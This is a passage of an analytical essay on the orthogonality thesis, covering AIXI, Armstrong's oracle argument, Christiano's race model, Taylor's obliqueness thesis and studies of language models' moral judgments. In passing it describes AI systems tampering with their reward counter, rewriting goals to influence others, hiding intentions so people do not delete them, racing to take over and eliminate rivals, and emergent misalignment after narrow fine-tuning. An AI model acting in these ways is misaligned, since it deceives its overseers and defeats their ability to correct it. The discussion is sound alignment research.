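In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss agents that change their own goals to influence others. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. For the change to benefit the agent, it usually has to care how others will treat it, and they have to be able to see at least part of its utility function. Suppose a machine promises Alice a reward for helping it. She knows it will have no reason to give her the reward once she has helped, so she doesn't help. If it visibly gives itself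 a strong dislike of breaking promises, she will. In their oddest example, a paperclip maximizer that expects to make enemies gives itself a loathing of green paperclips, so that anyone who wants to hurt it will make some.

Gandhi's reasoning stops an agent from moving directly to a goal it would hate, but it may not stop the agent from getting there through a series of changes, each of which it approves at the time. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By the standards of their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks make up for the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest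 that it should have ruled out later changes that were bad by its original standard.

They also imagine many equally advanced AIs competing for scarce resources, where even a slight disadvantage is fatal. Unless the AIs agree to limit the competition, the survivors might give up almost all their original goals and end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to surviving by influencing others. Competition would then have made them converge on a final goal, which need not be moral. A machine with no rivals would keep its original goal. The three therefore accept orthogonality if it means that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence in some environment, but reject it if it means that this is true in every environment. In the abstract of the published version, which Häggström posted on his blog, they add that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about the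 risks of advanced AI.

### Designs that accept any goal

The most direct way to show that an agent is possible is to describe one. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised a formula for an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and treats each as a hypothesis about the world. Shorter programs count for more. In simplified form, it chooses the action with the highest value of

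sum over all hypotheses h of 2^(−length of h) × (reward expected from the action if h is true).

AIXI's formula works for any reward. If the reward comes from a paperclip counter, AIXI will be as good at raising the count as it would have been at raising a measure of human happiness. Armstrong therefore thinks orthogonality seems true in the extreme theoretical case.

AIXI has limitations even as an ideal. It maximizes its reward signal, so it would willingly tamper with the counter and make no paperclips. The formula also doesn't let AIXI modify itself, so agents that can modify themselves might still all reject certain goals. Researchers have tried to address this by studying tiling agents, which can approve changes to themselves, or build successors, while preserving their goals. According to Arbital, the designs that existed by early 2017 could reflect on themselves fully and still left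 the choice of utility function free.

One objection is that nobody could ever run these agents. No computer can calculate AIXI's formula exactly, and the 2017 tiling agents needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that means 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of n symbols, a statement of five symbols takes about four billion steps, and the number of steps for ten symbols has 309 digits. These designs refute the claim that no possible mind could pursue an arbitrary goal, but a machine that could physically exist might still be limited in the goals it could pursue.

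Yudkowsky replies that believers in convergence would then have to claim that engineers can make these designs more efficient for a machine that protects sapient life, but not for one that makes paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect this. Paul Christiano takes the possibility of a difference of this kind more seriously, though he doesn't expect it to favor human values.

Armstrong imagines an agent like AIXI, with impossible resources, that wants paperclips and tries to design an ordinary machine to make them in our world. If it succeeds, its design is for a real paperclip maximizer, even though the designer could never exist. Anyone who denies orthogonality has to say that the agent would fail. They also have to say that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail, even if a truthful being had threatened to destroy everyone unless they produced such a design.

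The thought experiment can't prove that an efficient paperclip maximizer is possible, because if none is, the designer will fail however clever it is. But it does make denying the possibility seem strange. Armstrong's most persuasive example is the society itself, which he suggests treating as the intelligent system. A rich society that badly wanted paperclips could surely make a great many. Its members would probably want them for some further reason, but the society would behave in much the same way.

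### Designers who see it coming

Armstrong thinks convergence sounds plausible mainly because of the words people use for it. The claim that "all rational beings would follow the same morality" seems reasonable, but it seems absurd when reworded as "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task." He borrows a question from an online commenter, who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

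He then spells out what convergence would require. For the vast majority of goals, a superintelligence with that goal could exist, and so could a designer who shared the goal and was able to build a superintelligence. Yet any superintelligence the designer built would end up with a different goal, even if the designer knew about the danger and used every available trick to prevent it. A self-improving AI would also be unable to keep its own goal, however hard it tried.

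Armstrong also doesn't think such designers would be hard to find. A person with a gun to their head will work very hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. He suggests building a similar threat into an AI. One part, which wouldn't have to be very intelligent, would measure progress toward a goal and punish the rest of the AI when there was too little.

A believer in moral convergence might not be troubled by Armstrong's list. Suppose creationists tried to build a superintelligence that would never accept evolution. We would expect them to fail, even if they knew the danger, because the machine would examine the evidence for itself. A designer who wanted a machine indifferent to suffering might fail for the same reason. The list is convincing only if an unusual goal, unlike a false belief, doesn't impair reasoning. Defending that claim requires Hume's distinction.

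Armstrong also argues, independently of this, that accidents and mistakes would more naturally give superintelligent machines a wide range of goals than the same goals. So the machines may not have the goals we try to give them, as people sometimes argue, without converging. He admits that his case is weaker against incompleteness, since some types of goal might be impossible for such machines to have even if most are not.

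Armstrong's oracle argument describes how a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal could be built from two parts. The first is an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. The second is an AI of merely human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The weaker AI thinks of several possible actions, asks the oracle what would result from each, and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they act as a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. If no such system is possible, then no oracle is possible either, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

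The argument needs an oracle that only makes predictions, because one that had converged on morality could refuse to answer, or lie. A believer in convergence might doubt that anything so intelligent could remain a mere instrument, but they would then have to explain how skill at prediction leads to moral aims. That is harder than explaining how an agent that already has aims might come to revise them.

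Armstrong also suggests tricks, such as offering a benevolent superintelligence a large enough reward to work toward paperclips for a day, turning it off before it can collect, and repeating this the next day with a fresh copy. He concedes that such tricks may or may not work, depending on the details. But anyone who rejects orthogonality has to believe that no trick would ever work.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

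Yudkowsky used to believe in moral convergence. He had worked out his own ethical code by thinking hard, and it seemed obvious to him that intelligence had a lot to do with ethics. In an essay collected on the website Read the Sequences, he recalls concluding that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

By 1997 Yudkowsky had an argument for building a superintelligence as soon as possible, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome has zero value, so that possibility doesn't affect which action is best. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Humans have failed to find it, so we need a superintelligence to find it for us. He later decided that he had been treating "should" as a force that would bind any mind that discovered it. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel every possible mind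 was what people mean by "right".

Yudkowsky gave up the theory through his own work, not because a critic persuaded him. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him in 2000 that some people, probably including Brian Atkins, who was funding his research, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He still thought this was a small gap in a sound theory, and he set out to fill it by giving an AI a backup morality. For the first time, he had to think about how to put values into a machine that wouldn't find them by itself, and over the following years he came to see how much was wrong with the theory.

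Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its online supplement *Resources for Chapter 5* still includes, among the hopes that the book answers, the idea that intelligent AIs would discover that they ought to help us flourish. Another supplement, *Orthogonality*, continues a dialogue from the book between birdlike aliens who evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One of them insists that thirteen stones are correct and nine are not, and that this is a true answer to a question her species is born to ask. But she says that an alien that pursues other things "is not disagreeing with us" about nests.

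If morality is like this, cruelty really is wrong, but a machine could know exactly what we mean by that and still have no interest in avoiding cruelty. Many moral realists would reject the comparison because they think agony is bad regardless of which questions a species naturally asks.

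## Weaker claims of convergence and the evidence from trained models

Some people reject moral convergence but still think certain goals suit powerful agents better than others. They mostly don't expect these goals to be good for us.

### Some goals may cost more than others

On Arbital, Paul Christiano accepts that agents with unlimited computing power could probably pursue any goal, but points out that this does not settle questions of efficiency. He thinks that if orthogonality fails for real machines, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for a goal like making paperclips, so most of the plausible failures would be bad for humans.

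He describes several ways this could happen. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which work mainly to multiply themselves. An agent with a definite goal would have to keep suppressing them, whereas one that only wanted to spread its influence could let its character change as they competed. A complicated goal might also take more resources to apply, because it has to guide every part of a large system. The system could use a shorthand, such as "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even that might be longer than the simplest goals. Finally, useful algorithms might naturally aim to control their own sensory inputs, so a machine would have to use a fixed share of its resources to redirect them toward the outside world. That would handicap a paperclip maximizer as well as a machine with human values.

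Christiano used a toy model to estimate how much a small handicap would matter. Two projects race to take over the world, and the more productive one wins. Productivity varies randomly, and its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln 2, which corresponds to a factor of two. One project is typically 5 percent less productive, say because its machine has a costlier goal. The difference between the two logarithms then has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2, or about 0.98, and the handicapped project's chance of winning is

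Φ(ln 0.95 / 0.98) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.48,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x.

Christiano calls a loss of this size regrettable but far from catastrophic. By the same formula, a project half as productive as its rival wins 24 percent of the time, and one a tenth as productive wins about 1 percent of the time. He worries more about sloppy estimates, in which people think one approach to AI is 10 percent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 percent.

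He adds that a small, permanent handicap matters more if luck averages out over time. Suppose each project draws a new productivity a hundred times, and the project with the higher average log productivity wins. The handicapped project then wins 30 percent of the time, but with ten thousand draws its chance is less than one in ten million.

### Selection for intelligence itself

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted online in April 2026, draws on Nick Land, a British philosopher who welcomes the prospect of machines that leave human values behind. The author accepts that a paperclip maximizer could exist and that understanding morality wouldn't make a machine moral, but argues that when agents compete and improve themselves without end, those that care about becoming more intelligent have an advantage over those that don't. On this view, if goals converge on anything,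 they converge on intelligence itself. Since this is a claim about agents that actually arise and survive, it is closer to pragmatic inevitability than to the full convergence thesis.

On this view, survival, resources and intelligence start as means and become ends in themselves. Unlike a claw, which helps an animal in one niche, intelligence helps in all of them. The author thinks human history shows how goals grow along with intelligence. For example, an urge to explore the next valley has become a project to map the cosmic microwave background, and a craving for status has produced category theory. These examples suggest that intelligence changes what people pursue, but they are weaker evidence that everyone ends up pursuing the same thing, since most people have no interest in category theory.

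The author also thinks a narrow goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. People understand paperclips well enough to buy them, but a machine that plans in terms of fundamental physics has to keep translating between that physics and our rough idea of bent wire. Geraschenko wondered on Arbital whether a paperclip maximizer might loosen its definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. The machine also has to keep wanting paperclips after it discovers that the goal is an accident of its training, and it has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that just wants more intelligence supposedly avoids these disadvantages.

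It isn't clear that it does. "Intelligence" is at least as hard to define in terms of particles as "paperclip", so the rival has a translation problem too. And learning where a goal came from needn't weaken it. Many parents believe evolution gave them their love for their children, and they don't love their children any less because of it.

As in Yudkowsky's point about curiosity, a paperclip maximizer can value intelligence as a means and spend a billion years on research before it starts making paperclips. The essay's author grants this but says it doesn't settle whether the machine's motives would survive competition and reflection. But competition acts on what agents do. If the maximizer and its rival invest equally in research and defense, neither has an edge until the maximizer starts making paperclips, and it can wait until that is safe. The argument therefore depends on how much of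 a disadvantage it is to keep the goal in the meantime, which the author doesn't estimate. As in Christiano's race, even a tiny disadvantage could be decisive if the competition lasted long enough.

Competition might also favor something other than intelligence. One commenter on the essay points out that ants are enormously successful, and that many small, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author answers that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. People can also choose which systems survive. A comment on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI develops slowly and people delete any system that tries to do something harmful, the survivors will tend to be friendly. This works only if the systems don't hide their intentions.

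The essay treats early victory as the strongest objection. A machine with a stupid goal might not have to keep that goal under competition forever, because it could win once and eliminate its rivals. The essay replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, watch for surprises and keep control of its descendants, all of which takes intelligence. But this shows only that the winner would need intelligence, which is compatible with wanting only paperclips. With no rivals left, nobody could exploit its attachment to them. Selection could continue inside the winner if Christiano is right about processes that multiply themselves, though he offers that only as a possibility.

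The essay lists findings that would count against its claim, such as capable models keeping their literal training targets even when their concepts change, or agents with narrow goals routinely beating agents that pursue intelligence.

### Goals that drift without converging

Jessica Taylor, who also takes inspiration from Land, rejects his conclusion. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, posted in 2024, she argues that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that not all agents end up with the same values. She doubts that real agents divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that don't change, as defenders of strong orthogonality suppose.

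One of her arguments is that agents with limited intelligence often have inconsistent preferences, and more intelligent ones tend to get rid of them, so some values fit some levels of intelligence better than others. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer, and would go round in circles until they ran out of money. Geraschenko made a similar point on Arbital. Yudkowsky replied that the arguments that depend on orthogonality still work if we consider only agents without circular preferences. He seems to be right, since a paperclip maximizer's preferences can be consistent.

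Taylor's argument from changing concepts is more troubling. Agents express their goals in terms of what they think exists, which changes as they become more intelligent. People who learn physics sometimes feel that free will and morality are fake, and don't know how their old values apply to the world physics describes. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate a goal from an old set of concepts into a new one. She suspects that paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and seem less natural as a category to more intelligent ones. If so, a machine might have to decide for itself what its goal now means, and two machines that started with the same goal could decide differently.

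She also argues that we can't always tell beliefs and values apart from behavior. Imagine two people deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Ann thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rain, puts the benefit of an umbrella in the rain at 10, and puts the nuisance of carrying one on a dry day at 1. Bob thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent, but puts the benefit at 4 and the nuisance at 1.6. Their expected benefits and costs are

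Ann: 0.2 × 10 = 2 against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Bob: 0.5 × 4 = 2 against 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8

so both take the umbrella, and nobody could tell from this choice which of them is more worried about rain and which cares more about getting wet. Taylor infers that if intelligence constrains beliefs, it probably constrains values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. It shows that there are several ways to describe the same behavior, but Ann could learn more about the weather without coming to care any less about getting wet.

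Taylor uses logical induction as a model of how values might drift. This algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and their probabilities can end up anywhere, but they don't stay where they started, because the algorithm keeps revising them to fit better with its other probabilities. Taylor thinks values may behave the same way. Her rough guess is that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", which she describes as almost fully convergent, though she admits that it's unclear what this number measures.

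The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that alignment would matter just as much if Taylor were right. As long as superintelligences can end up with different values, and we could accept only some of those values, it matters which kind people build. He thought that in practice her view was much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Land's.

### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an agent needs values in order to think at all. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves. Nobody could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent therefore has to work out what to ignore, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Animals cope because evolution gave them fears, tastes and interests that direct their attention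 to what matters. Heylighen argues that a machine with a single goal and no such values would be unable to narrow down the possibilities.

Heylighen thinks language models avoid the problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. A model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will probably continue with "wrong", because people usually write that. A model asked to design a paperclip factory won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because hardly any of its training text makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that orthogonality doesn't apply to these models.

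An agent needs some way to ignore what doesn't matter, but what matters depends on its goal. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10^88 sequences of moves, and their only goal is to win. A paperclip maximizer could similarly learn to notice steel and ignore poetry. Heylighen may be right that today's language models can't easily separate knowledge from values, but Arbital's account of the orthogonality thesis allows for this, since the thesis doesn't require every type of agent to be able to have every goal. He also says that developers have to train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions. They wouldn't need to if imitating human writing were enough to make a model behave well.

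### Do more capable models agree about morality?

If language models absorb our values, we should expect them to agree with one another, whether or not moral convergence is true. For example, Delphi, an early system for predicting moral judgments, was trained on 1.75 million human judgments, mostly from educated Americans, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. Systems trained on those judgments would probably agree about a great deal, but only because they had learned from the same people.

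Researchers have tested agreement most directly with the Moral Machine, an online study that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to the human answers, even after adjusting for differences between model families, but that a substantial improvement would take a model at least ten times larger. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, though the largest models gained less from doing so. The paper suggests that larger models may be approaching a shared moral outlook that reflects the range of views in their training data, or may simply be answering more consistently.

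Such results call for caution because, according to the survey, larger models tend to exaggerate human preferences, giving nearly the same answer every time where people are divided. Suppose 70 percent of people would spare the younger of two pedestrians. Two people picked at random would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time, but two models that always followed the majority would agree every time. Models can therefore agree with one another more than people do without any of them having learned more about ethics. Their judgments also change with the language of the question, though a moral truth presumably wouldn't depend on language.

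Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite using a different test. He gave models from most of the major developers a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgments rest on several foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty. He then compared their answers with those of a representative sample of people. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from the people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable.

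The two findings are compatible, because models could agree about whom a car should spare and still disagree about how much loyalty matters. But a believer in moral convergence would expect more capable models to agree more on both tests. Kirgis's result is some evidence against that, though the models might have diverged because developers train them differently after the initial stage.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examines preferences more broadly. It presents evidence that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training, and considers whether these systems converge. If models' preferences became more similar as the models became more capable, that would be more interesting than agreement about car accidents and would support a claim like pragmatic inevitability. It still wouldn't show that intelligence was responsible, because the most capable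 models learn from much of the same text. A better test would be to train some models on writing from societies with conflicting moral codes and see whether the more capable ones still became more alike.

### Does intelligence help with morality as it does with facts?

People who compare moral truths to mathematical ones should expect more intelligent models to be better at recognizing both moral and factual truths, and harder to talk out of them. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models on factual and moral questions and then put misleading social pressure on them. On the factual questions, more capable models were much better at resisting the pressure, with a correlation of −0.78 between capability and vulnerability. On the moral questions, the correlation was +0.03, so capability made no apparent difference.

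The models were also more vulnerable on moral questions overall. Among questions they first answered correctly, vulnerability averaged 37.1 percent on moral questions and 31.8 percent on factual ones. The gap remained even for moral answers in which the models had been highly confident.

This result counts against the comparison with mathematics, but it comes from only nine models. By a rough calculation, the true correlation on moral questions could be anywhere from about −0.65 to +0.68. The models also answered only 50.3 percent of the moral questions correctly before anyone pressured them, which is close to chance. Either the models were bad at these questions or the questions had no clear answers. If many answers were correct only by chance, it isn't surprising that they changed under pressure.

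### Knowing what is right and doing something else

A model that knew every moral truth would support moral convergence only if that knowledge moved it to act. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which researchers detected moral categories in the internal activity of language models, so the models do more than repeat stock phrases about right and wrong. Yet other researchers have found what they call moral hypocrisy, in which a model endorses a principle in the abstract but makes concrete judgments that conflict with it. Models also adjust their moral justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking.

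We would expect this if a model could represent morality without being committed to it. But the evidence for hypocrisy comes from comparing one set of answers with another, so it might show confusion instead of indifference. People also endorse principles they apply badly.

Emergent misalignment is more relevant because it involves a change in how a model behaves. If engineers train a finished model further on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, the model may also start to behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, since it shows up much more on some questions than on others.

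To find out why, they tried different training schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. A model's internal activity on a question before the extra training partly predicted how badly it would behave on that question afterward. The extra training also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated ones.

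The model presumably still knows that people disapprove of the things it now does, since a little training on insecure code is unlikely to erase what it has read about ethics. If so, this knowledge didn't stop it from behaving badly. However, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' behavior, not their moral knowledge. Universalist moral internalists can also reply that the model isn't intelligent enough for their claim to apply, or deny that it truly understands right and wrong. That denial would be more convincing if they could say in advance what would count as understanding.

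The same experiments are also evidence against the idea that developers can change one of a language model's aims without affecting the others. Training on a narrow task changed behavior that nobody had targeted, which fits Taylor's view that values are entangled better than the view that a machine's goal is a separate component.
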